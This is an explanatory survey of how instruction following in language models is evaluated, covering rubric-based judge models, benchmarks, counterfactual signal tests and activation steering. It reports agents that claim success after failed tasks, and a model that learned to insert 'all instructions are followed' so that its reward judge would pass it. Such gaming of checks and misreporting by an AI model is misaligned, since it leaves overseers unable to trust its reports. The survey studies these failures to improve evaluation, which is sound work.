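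In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested changes to rubrics for student essays and for InFoBench responses. Adding examples and context tended to bring model judges closer to human graders, while making criteria more complex tended to move them further away. The effect also depended on the judge. For word choice in one set of essays, adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human grades from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.507.

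An evaluator might look for unclear items by running several judges, then rewrite the items they disagree on. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested an automated version of this with five judges from three companies. On news summaries, the rewriting raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other items had almost no effect, so the choice of items mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and casual chats, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

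Judges can therefore agree on an interpretation that people don't share. All five would probably agree that the plan with peanut sauce "refers to the user's allergy". It is safer to test a new item on a few responses that people have already labeled, including at least one hollow pass.

The wording of a rubric can matter more than which judge applies it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude models of different sizes gave the same answer on 97.0% to 98.1% of 4,806 checks, and a badly revised rubric failed in the same way with each of them. These judges all come from one company, so the result may not hold for a more varied group.

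### Benchmarks that use rubrics

Several public benchmarks grade instruction following with rubrics. The table draws on comparisons in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of the criteria | What the prompts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | 1,852 | Synthetic | The same instruction with more and more constraints |
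| InFoBench | 500 | Human experts | Content, language, style, format and number |
| ComplexBench | About 1,150 | Human writers | Constraints that depend on each other, such as "if the text is a poem, then..." |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | Human experts | Six or more instructions at once, long conversations, and instructions from a developer |

Cost is the main reason to use a judge model for this work. On the 50 instructions that the experts graded, Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the experts' majority on 89% of the questions and cost $19.40. Crowd workers matched the majority on 84% for $187.50, and the experts cost about $1,416. ComplexBench combines a judge model with programs that check its simpler constraints.

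InFoBench reports the share of all criteria that a model meets, much like instruction-level accuracy in IFEval. AdvancedIF counts a response as successful only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. GPT-5 had the highest average in AdvancedIF's original results, at 77.9%.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single mistake by the judge can fail a response that meets every criterion. Suppose a response meets all seven criteria, and the judge is right 95% of the time on each, with independent errors. The response then passes only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of the time. A response that breaks one criterion passes only if the judge misses that failure, so for a model that usually complies, the judge's errors mostly lower the score. AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.723 against human labels in a test by He and colleagues, so some of the reported failures are probably the judge's errors.

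### Early evidence from pairs of responses

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the first careful test of judges on instruction following. LLMBar has 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, only one response follows the instruction, and the judge has to pick that one. The researchers adapted 100 pairs from existing collections and designed the other 319 to mislead the judge.

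For the largest group of misleading pairs, the researchers paired an instruction with a similar one that asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, while the other response, usually from a stronger model, answered the similar one. The second response was often better written but didn't follow the original instruction. For other pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction or an attractive but wrong response, and the researchers wrote 46 pairs by hand.

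They then had ChatGPT judge each candidate pair eight times, using four prompts, each with the responses in both orders. They dropped the pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly most of the time and checked the rest by hand. On a sample of 80 pairs from the whole benchmark, two experts agreed 94% of the time, so the right answers were clear to people.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones, where guessing would get 50%. The best prompt raised accuracy on the misleading pairs to 82.8%. Under that prompt, GPT-4 had to put following the instruction first, and to write its own answer and criteria for the instruction before choosing.

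With the same general rules in the prompt, GPT-4 scored lower on the misleading pairs when it reasoned first (76.6%) than when it gave only a verdict (80.8%). Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often favored the more polished response in its reasoning.

GPT-4 did worst on the kinds of constraints that verifiers check, such as an exact word count or a ban on one letter. Even with the best prompt, it chose correctly only 55.6% of the time. Evaluators should therefore move such items from the judge's rubric to a verifier.

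### Judging one criterion at a time

LLMBar tests choices between whole responses, whereas a rubric needs a correct verdict on each item. RubricEval, which Pan and colleagues published in March 2026, has 3,486 such judgments. Each consists of an instruction, a real response from a model, one criterion and a label. The researchers made the labels in three steps:

1. Four judge models marked the whole checklist for each response in one pass. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
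2. The same four models judged each remaining criterion again, this time individually and with reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label and the judgment joined the easy subset, which has 2,034 judgments.
3. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their reasons and gave verdicts. If these two agreed, the judgment joined the hard subset, which has 1,452. The researchers dropped the rest.

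Human annotators checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85.0% of them.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of criteria:

Balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria marked as met + share of unmet criteria marked as unmet) ÷ 2

A judge that always answered "yes" would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.41% on the easy subset and 55.97% on the hard one, only slightly better than guessing, although many benchmarks had used it as their judge. GPT-5.1 scored 72.28%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.04% and o3 84.81%.

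The top score overstates o3's accuracy, because o3 helped make the hard labels. A criterion is in the hard subset only if the four original judges disagreed about it twice, so at least one of them was wrong each time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were two of those judges, which helps explain their low scores of 63.08% and 55.65%. Even the easy subset leaves out every criterion on which the judges agreed the first time, so neither subset shows how often a judge errs on an ordinary set of responses.

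Pan and colleagues also compared ways of judging on a sample from both subsets. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63.40% | 60.95% |
| Whole checklist, reasoning first | 70.44% | 69.90% |
| Separate items, verdict only | 75.47% | 68.95% |
| Separate items, reasoning first | 82.17% | 77.38% |

Both changes helped both judges, but the benchmark's design exaggerates the gain from marking items separately. The researchers kept only criteria that had caused disagreement when judges marked a whole checklist, and the easy labels came from marking items separately, partly with GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-32B took no part in the labeling and still gained 16 points from the two changes together.

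The benefit from reasoning contrasts with LLMBar's results. This may be because a judge comparing two whole responses can find many reasons to prefer the more polished one, while a judge with a single criterion has less opportunity to consider other qualities. The two studies also used different models.

The method and the judge can change a model's score considerably. When three judges marked the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B using whole checklists without reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave a compliance score of 55% and GPT-4o gave 80%. When they marked each item separately with reasoning, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A published compliance score therefore means little without the name of the judge and the method.

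### How newer judges perform

Peng and colleagues tested more recent judges on 2,458 criteria with human labels. The judges graded research reports and records of models working on code. Two groups of people independently labeled every criterion and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then resolved the disagreements. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over types of criteria.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
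|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| People, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the people. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research ethics, found something similar. GPT-5.5 matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.8% of about 1,000 responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5%. The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the full set of responses, so they probably disagree with people on some of the same responses.

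These benchmarks favor criteria with clear answers, and judges do less well where experts disagree. Han and Kim had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, mark medical conversations against the same criteria that physicians had used. The judges' majority verdict had an F1 score of at most 0.689 against the physicians' majority. The judges used low reasoning settings, which may have made them somewhat less accurate, and disagreement among the physicians limits how well any judge can do.

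Peng and colleagues found two common types of error. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as full compliance. In an example based on a real case, a hidden instruction told an assistant never to reveal secrets from a file or mention this rule. When a user asked for a password-like key from the file, the assistant refused but explained that it had a strict rule against exposing secrets. Asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, the judge wrongly answered "yes", apparently because of the refusal.

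The other error is to add requirements that aren't in the criterion, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 tended to do this with coding records but was more lenient with research reports, so an evaluator can't assume a judge that is strict on one task will be strict on another.

Their results also help show how much it matters to judge each item separately. With research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, putting several criteria in one call changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes for the better. With coding records, which averaged about 49,400 tokens, putting four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested judge's score, often by 10 points or more. For a short reply like the dinner plan, one pass with a strong judge may be good enough, and an evaluator can check this by judging a sample both in one pass and item by item.

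### What misleads a judge

A judge choosing between two responses can be swayed by features unrelated to compliance, such as the order of the responses. When Zeng and colleagues swapped the responses in LLMBar pairs, GPT-4 with a plain prompt kept its choice 90.6% of the time. A version of Falcon, an open model, did so only 12% of the time when it reasoned before choosing. The usual defence is to judge each pair in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie. Judging one response at a time avoids order effects.

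The effects of length and tone on a judge are harder to remove. Chehbouni and colleagues review studies in which judges favored longer responses, and one in which adding an apology could make a safety judge classify unsafe text as harmless. A narrow criterion, such as whether a dish is free of peanuts, helps because length and politeness have no bearing on it. To test whether it helps enough, an evaluator can add a friendly but irrelevant paragraph to each response that failed, judge the responses again, and count any new pass as an error.

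Claims of compliance within a response can also influence the judge. When He and colleagues trained a model with a judge's verdicts as the reward, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge sometimes accepted them as true. They added two criteria to every rubric, one for whether the response was free of long self-evaluation and one for whether it was complete. This fixed the problem in their experiments.

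An empty opener such as "Keeping your daughter's allergy in mind" could have the same effect, because it claims that the plan complies before the judge reads the recipes. To test for this, the evaluator can delete the opener and repeat the judgment. If the verdict on whether every dish is safe changes, the judge was relying on the claim. Asking the judge to list the ingredients it checked, and only then give a verdict, would also make this error easier to spot.

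Judges also tend to favor responses from their own model family, according to several studies in the same review. An evaluator who compares models from two companies should therefore use a judge from a third, or at least check whether the ranking stays the same with a different judge.

Telling the judge to be strict is less dependable. In tests on a fifth of their data, Peng and colleagues told judges to accept only explicit and complete compliance. On coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. A strict prompt can reduce hollow passes but add false failures, so it needs testing with the judge that will use it.

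Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Judges from different companies make more varied mistakes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, an average of 16.1% of errors overlapped on research reports and 20.6% on coding records.

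A majority vote among different judges is still a poor way to settle hard cases. On a set of human-labeled judgments, Pan and colleagues found that four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while o3 alone was right on 79.9% of the same cases. An evaluator with limited time can therefore accept most unanimous verdicts and have a person decide the disputed ones. The person should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because judges can all make the same mistake. The evaluator can then use the error rates in that sample to correct the final score.

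## Testing compliance by changing the signal and watching behavior

A verifier or a judge examines a finished response. It can show that a letter contains the word "repair", but not whether the instruction put it there. To find out, an evaluator can change the signal and see whether the behavior changes too. The simplest measure compares how often the behavior occurs with and without the signal:

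Effect = (rate of the behavior with the signal) − (rate without it)

Suppose an evaluator has a model write letters to landlords about broken heating. When the prompt requires the word "repair", 92% of the letters contain it. When the prompt doesn't mention the word, 85% still do, because people often use it when writing on this topic. The instruction accounts for only 7 percentage points of the 92%.

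The effect measures how much control the instruction gives. It isn't a corrected compliance rate, because a letter that would have contained the word anyway still meets the constraint. Only 15% of the letters would have lacked the word without the instruction, which cut that share by about half. If the required word were "labyrinth", which hardly any such letter would contain by default, a 92% compliance rate would be almost entirely due to the instruction.

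An average can also hide changes in both directions. On 100 prompts, a gain of 7 points could mean that 7 letters gained the word, or that 12 gained it and 5 lost it. Running both versions of every prompt lets the evaluator count gains and losses separately.

### Removing the signal

*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints from real conversations, uses this comparison to choose which constraints to test. It sampled responses to 100 tasks without giving any constraint, then dropped the constraints that the responses tended to meet anyway. A requirement to be snarky is kept because models are rarely snarky by default, while a requirement to use the word "repair" in a letter about heating would probably be dropped.

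When a prompt has several constraints, the evaluator can remove one at a time. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) does this without generating new responses. The method keeps one response fixed and has a model calculate how likely each token is under two prompts:

Shift = log p(token, given all the constraints) − log p(token, given all but one)

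If the probability of "repair" is 40% with the constraint and 10% without it, the shift is log 4, or about 1.4. A shift near zero means the constraint has little effect on that token's probability, and a negative shift means the constraint makes the token less likely. The other constraints stay in the prompt because they can affect how a model carries out the one being tested. For example, a word limit may change how a model fits in a required keyword.

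Removing a signal can also reveal its unrequested effects. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real conversations where users gave the model a role, such as cardiologist. They wrote one version of each request with the role and one without, then added the same IFEval-style constraints to both. A judge model graded both responses against the same checklist, which didn't mention the role. The table shows how adding the role changed the scores, in percentage points of each scale.

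| Model | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

The role made most models' answers more expert, even when the researchers controlled for length. But all eight models became much worse at following the constraints. In one example, the prompt asks for a clinical guideline that starts with a title in double angle brackets, but the model playing a cardiologist starts with an ordinary heading. A test of the persona alone would have missed this decline. Ji and colleagues also conclude that roles lead models to invent more references and other specifics, but the evidence is weaker because the changes are small and two models improved slightly.

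The comparison is cleanest for the first reply. After that, a simulated user responded to what the model had written, so the two conversations could diverge for reasons only indirectly related to the role.

A signal can change a model's behavior without changing its success rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested coding agents with and without context files, which hold instructions for working on a particular software project. The agents generally followed the instructions, and they ran more tests and explored more of the code. Costs rose, but the share of tasks they completed didn't change significantly. The files worked if the developers wanted more testing, but there is little sign that they helped the agents fix more bugs.

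### Rewording the signal or changing its numbers

A model that understands a constraint should follow it in any reasonable wording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this with IFEval++, which adds nine variants, or "cousin prompts", to each IFEval prompt. Three variants reword the prompt, and three add a constraint that doesn't conflict with the original ones. The last three change a number in the constraint (for example, "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words"), or change the task if there is no number.

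A language model wrote the variants and another checked them for errors, with the verifiers' code in its prompt. The score for each group is all or nothing:

reliable@k = 1 if the responses to all k prompts pass, and 0 otherwise

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten prompts in only 78.4% of groups. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%. The rankings also changed. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

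Some of the drop comes from the scoring rule. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain groups. An evaluator should therefore also report the average pass rate across the variants, which would show how much harder the variants are than the originals.

Rewording caused the fewest failures for most models. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changed numbers or tasks and 86.5% for added constraints. But the verifiers checked only the original constraints, so a model could ignore the added one and still pass.

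In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues varied only the word limit. They took 48 prompts and asked Qwen3-8B to write at least, at most or around a set number of words, using every multiple of ten from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though the new limit is looser and a person who understood the first would have no trouble with the second.

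Pass rates alone can't show whether a model's output length changes with the requested length. A model that always writes 300 words passes every "at most" limit of 300 words or more, even if it ignores the limit. The evaluator can check for this by plotting actual length against requested length for constraints such as "around 300 words" and "around 600 words". A model that obeys should write about twice as much for the larger number.

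### Reversing the signal against the model's habits

Models usually add comments to code and bullet points to advice, so instructions to do these things are weak tests. The opposite instructions are stronger tests, because a model that ignores them will usually fail. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the example answers that developers use to train chat models, then reversed these patterns to create test instructions. Language models generated more questions from experts' examples, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 questions in eight categories, half in English and half in Chinese.

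The table shows three models' scores on the English questions. Claude Opus 4 was in its reasoning mode.

| Category | Habit it works against | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Assuming the question is sound | 56.7 | 29.6 | 65.9 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Writing clean text | 88.4 | 83.7 | 68.2 |
| Code without comments | Explaining code | 82.9 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
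| Counter-conventional formatting | Using lists and paragraphs | 68.4 | 47.5 | 71.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answering correctly | 78.9 | 90.3 | 32.6 |
| Instructional induction | Using fixed solution patterns | 70.6 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Expecting tidy prompts | 84.6 | 61.1 | 77.8 |
| Counterfactual answering | Relying on known facts | 82.1 | 85.2 | 75.9 |
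| **Overall** | | **75.7** | **67.2** | **64.6** |

No model is uniformly good or bad at following counterintuitive instructions. Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers on request 90.3% of the time but did poorly when it had to correct a question, while GPT-OSS-120B showed almost the opposite pattern. A single score for all such instructions would hide these differences.

Models that reason before answering did better. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 on the English questions, and the non-reasoning version scored 40.3. The non-reasoning version ranked fifth among the compared models on IFEval but at least eight places lower on *Inverse IFEval*. Reasoning may help because it lets a model draft an answer and notice that it has slipped back into its usual style, but these scores don't test that explanation.

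Judge models graded the responses and initially agreed with human experts 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 98% by choosing a different judge and prompt for each category. If they used the same responses to choose the judges and prompts and to measure agreement, 98% is probably too high.

Zhang and colleagues compare the benchmark to an IQ test, whose puzzles are also unlike everyday problems, and don't claim that people need such instructions. Low scores need careful interpretation too, because a model that won't give a false answer may be obeying a different signal, its developer's rules about honesty. An evaluator can run a less contentious test by requesting a harmless property and then its absence, such as advice with bullet points and advice without them. A model that uses bullet points both times passes half the test but has shown no control over them.

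### Replacing the signal with an irrelevant one

Another design keeps an instruction in the prompt but makes it useless. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used it before chat models were common. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to go with the two sentences, in five categories:

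- instructive, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?"
- moderately misleading, such as "Can that be paraphrased as...?"
- extremely misleading, such as "is this a sports news?"
- irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock
- null, with only the two sentences

The correct answer always depended on whether the second sentence followed from the first, whatever the template asked. If a model relied on the instructions, useless ones should have hurt its performance.

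Most models, including the largest, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), learned the task from labeled examples just as quickly with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates gave mixed results, though every model did significantly worse with at least one of the two misleading categories. Models did much worse overall with null templates, so having some text between the sentences seems to have helped even when the meaning of that text did not help.

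The labeled examples weaken this as evidence about obedience, because a model can learn the task from them and depend less on the instruction. The tests without examples provide stronger evidence. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an early model trained to follow instructions, did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, which had the most training on instructions, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the categories, but it still did surprisingly well with some of the useless templates.

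These models are far behind current ones, but the design is still useful because a model can score well on a familiar task while ignoring the instruction. The test gives stronger evidence when the replacement instruction asks for a different but equally clear answer, as in the experiment that gave small models a new objective for the same input.

### Asking for different amounts

Many signals are a matter of degree, such as "make this slightly more formal". *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a point whose coordinates are four measured properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request to rewrite a text specifies a move from the source point to a goal point, and the model's output lands at a different point from the goal.

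Steering error = distance from the output to the goal

Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts. Miscalibration means moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction. Side effects, which they call orthogonality, are movements at right angles to it:

Miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) ÷ (distance from source to goal)

Side effects = (error at right angles to that direction) ÷ (distance from source to output)

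Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal.

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Goal | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The user asked for an increase of 0.4 in difficulty, and the model delivered 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. Formality should have stayed the same but rose by 0.4. The output is therefore √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, from the source, and side effects are 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The steering error, which is the output's distance from the target, is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41. A test of difficulty alone would show that the model made three-quarters of the requested change but would miss the larger, unrequested change in formality.

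If the model had returned the source unchanged, the steering error would have been 0.40, slightly better than for its actual output. There would have been no side effects, but miscalibration would have been 1. An evaluator who reports only side effects would therefore reward a model for returning the source unchanged. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 135 of 1,024 cases.

The main test had 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of each property at random. Miscalibration fell with model size, from a median of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects barely improved with size, and even Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.718.

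When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. The two usually go together in ordinary writing, but they can move separately here because the difficulty formula uses the length of words and sentences, while the formality formula uses the mix of parts of speech.

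More detailed prompts improved calibration but left large side effects. Generating several responses and keeping the closest one worked better. The best of four responses from Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single response from GPT-4.1. The smaller model could therefore produce good rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first attempt.

Chang and colleagues also trained this model on a simpler version of the test, with only difficulty and formality. Using the whole steering error as the reward cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119 and ended the copying. Rewarding only low side effects cut side effects to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463, so the reward needs to include both side effects and miscalibration.

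All four properties are calculated with rules such as counting words and syllables, so a text of long, meaningless words could score at the requested difficulty. Chang and colleagues used a judge model and manual review to remove rewrites unrelated to the source. This filter catches the worst cases but misses rewrites that stay on topic and change a fact.

### Acting on a preference

A model can repeat a signal without acting on it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval to test for this. A user states or implies a preference early in a conversation, talks about other things, and then asks a question whose obvious answer would violate the preference. For example, someone who dislikes jazz might ask what to do in New Orleans.

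A judge model checks separately whether the response violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and is helpful. These checks distinguish four types of failure. A model may be unaware of the preference, make up a false one, avoid violating it by giving no useful answer, or correctly acknowledge it and then violate it. The last type is called an inconsistency violation. An example is "Since you don't like jazz, start at Preservation Hall", because Preservation Hall is a jazz venue.

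After ten turns of conversation, most models followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time, mainly because they overlooked it. On questions about restaurants for travelers, a short reminder to consider the user's preferences raised the rate from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 7% to 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But with reminders or other help, models also produced inconsistency violations, responses that mention the preference and then fail to follow it. Counting mentions of the preference would therefore overstate the improvement. Zhao and colleagues manually checked 200 of the judge's evaluations and found errors in 5%.

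Every question in PrefEval calls for using the preference, so a model that always used it would get a perfect score. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by putting the same preference and request into two situations, only one of which calls for using the preference. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has enough credit for it in one version, but only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn in the other.

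Selectivity = (rate of using the preference when it fits) − (rate of using it when it doesn't)

The benchmark has 1,227 pairs and two tests, and a model that always or never uses the preference scores zero. In one test, the model chooses among four replies. One of these departs from the preference and says so, and another departs from it without comment, so the test distinguishes mentioning the preference from acting on it. In the other test, the model writes its own answers, and a pair succeeds only if both answers suit their situations.

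| Model | Selectivity when choosing | Uses the preference in both written answers | Both written answers suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the affordable coffee when it could see the four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to "Skip the urn" and go to another shop later. Evidently, recognizing the right behavior in a list was much easier for the model than producing it.

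Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to check what the scores depended on. Without the situation, selectivity fell to about zero for all five models they tested, so the models had been using the situation to choose. Written answers matched the preference far less often without the stored preferences. Telling GPT-6 Astra to consider whether a preference applies, as well as whether it is true, reduced its use of the preference in both answers from 71.0% to 54.0%.

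The figures for written answers exclude pairs in which the model hedged, as in "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company", though some users would find such an answer reasonable. A judge model decided whether each answer relied on the preference, and counted implicit reliance as use. These rules may make the models look somewhat less flexible than they are, but they are unlikely to explain a success rate below 20%.

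### Checking the result instead of the report

An agent that uses software tools can change things outside the conversation, so an evaluator can check those changes instead of the agent's words. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how agents handle customers' requests under a company's policy. A program compares the company's database after the conversation with the state it should be in. If the agent writes "Your refund has been processed" but the database has no refund, the attempt fails.

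Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often models falsely claimed success in 9,876 attempts at τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. They did so in 45% of failed airline attempts and 47% of failed retail attempts, but only 3% of failed telecom attempts, where the simulated user could also check and change the system. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, older models reported success in 75.8% of the failed attempts in which they gave a verdict.

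Agents that control robots also report success when they have failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. The failure was often visible in the last images the agent had received. A separate judge given only those images identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) distinguishes overclaims, where an agent reports success after failing, from underclaims, where it reports failure after succeeding. OpenAI's Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, while two systems using Claude Opus correctly reported 14 of 38 and 12 of 41. Some of the other failed attempts reached a budget limit before the agent made any claim, so an evaluator should count missing reports separately from overclaims.

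Giving the transcript to a judge model doesn't solve the problem. Advani tested five judges with several prompts on τ²-bench, and none scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the agent ended with confident language, the judges were more likely to classify the task as finished, whether or not it was.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge with the database check on 2,160 attempts. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an attempt twice, but it agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time. In 11 attempts that human annotators examined, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as canceling a reservation that didn't qualify. The judge passed at least 10 of them. A stronger judge passed 6. When it also had the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the correct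 attempts.

A much simpler program caught all 11. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. But someone has to specify whether each task calls for a change, which a company usually can't do for live requests. The program would also pass an agent that booked the wrong flight, because the task called for a change and the agent made one.

An agent that does nothing useful can pass even a full comparison of the database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. An agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Evaluators should therefore run a do-nothing agent as a baseline and report tasks that require a change separately from those that don't.

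An agent can also reach the right result by the wrong procedure, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls corrupt success. For example, it might refund a customer who was entitled to the money without first confirming the customer's identity. According to Advani, *Beyond Task Completion* found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes that the benchmark had reported. In *MultiVerse*, where many failed attempts broke only an instruction, models did worst on instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. An evaluator can check compliance with some of these instructions from a log of the agent's actions. For example, the log would show which files an agent opened after being told to "read each file individually", an instruction discussed in *The Compliance Gap*.

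### Cost, chance and changes for the wrong reason

Comparing behavior with and without a signal takes at least two responses per prompt, and IFEval++ takes ten times as many responses as IFEval. Evaluators can save money by running the full set of variants on a sample of prompts, then looking more closely at the constraints where the results vary.

Models often give different responses to the same prompt, so some differences between conditions are due to chance. For two separate sets of n responses, the standard error of the effect is:

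√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ n]

Here p₁ is the rate with the signal and p₀ the rate without it. For rates of 92% and 85% with 100 letters in each set, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 16 points, so the instruction may have had no effect. With 1,000 letters in each set, the interval is about 4 to 10 points.

Yao and colleagues measure this variation with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o scored below 25% on retail tasks with k = 8. Dong and colleagues change the prompt for each attempt when measuring reliable@k, so an evaluator needs both measures to tell whether a model is sensitive to wording or just inconsistent.

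Collecting more responses won't rule out the possibility that "repair" might appear more often just because it is in the prompt. The evaluator can test this by adding a sentence that contains the word but doesn't ask the model to use it, such as "I live above a shoe repair shop." If 91% of the letters then contain "repair", the word's presence in the prompt accounts for 6 points of the 7-point increase.

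The instruction could also add the word without making the letters more useful. Suppose a judge finds that 84% of the letters ask the landlord to fix the heating, with or without the instruction. The instruction then increases use of the word by 7 percentage points but doesn't change how often the letters ask for the repair.

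## Measuring whether activation steering changes more than word choice

Like the instruction to use "repair", activation steering can fail by adding a concept's words to a response without changing its substance. For example, a school committee might steer a model toward frugality before asking it for a concert plan. The model might describe "a thrifty, budget-friendly evening" but choose a theatre the committee can't afford. An evaluator who only counted frugal words would score this plan as a success.

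### How a steering vector works

A common way to build a steering vector is called difference in means. A researcher collects some responses that express the concept and some that don't, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Averaging each set and subtracting gives the vector:

steering vector = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

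As the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this vector to its activations:

steered activation = original activation + α × steering vector

The number α is the steering strength. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for frugal responses and (1, 1) for the others. The vector is the difference between the averages, (2, 0), and a strength of 1.5 changes an activation of (0, 4) to (3, 4). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the model's later layers turn the change into different words.

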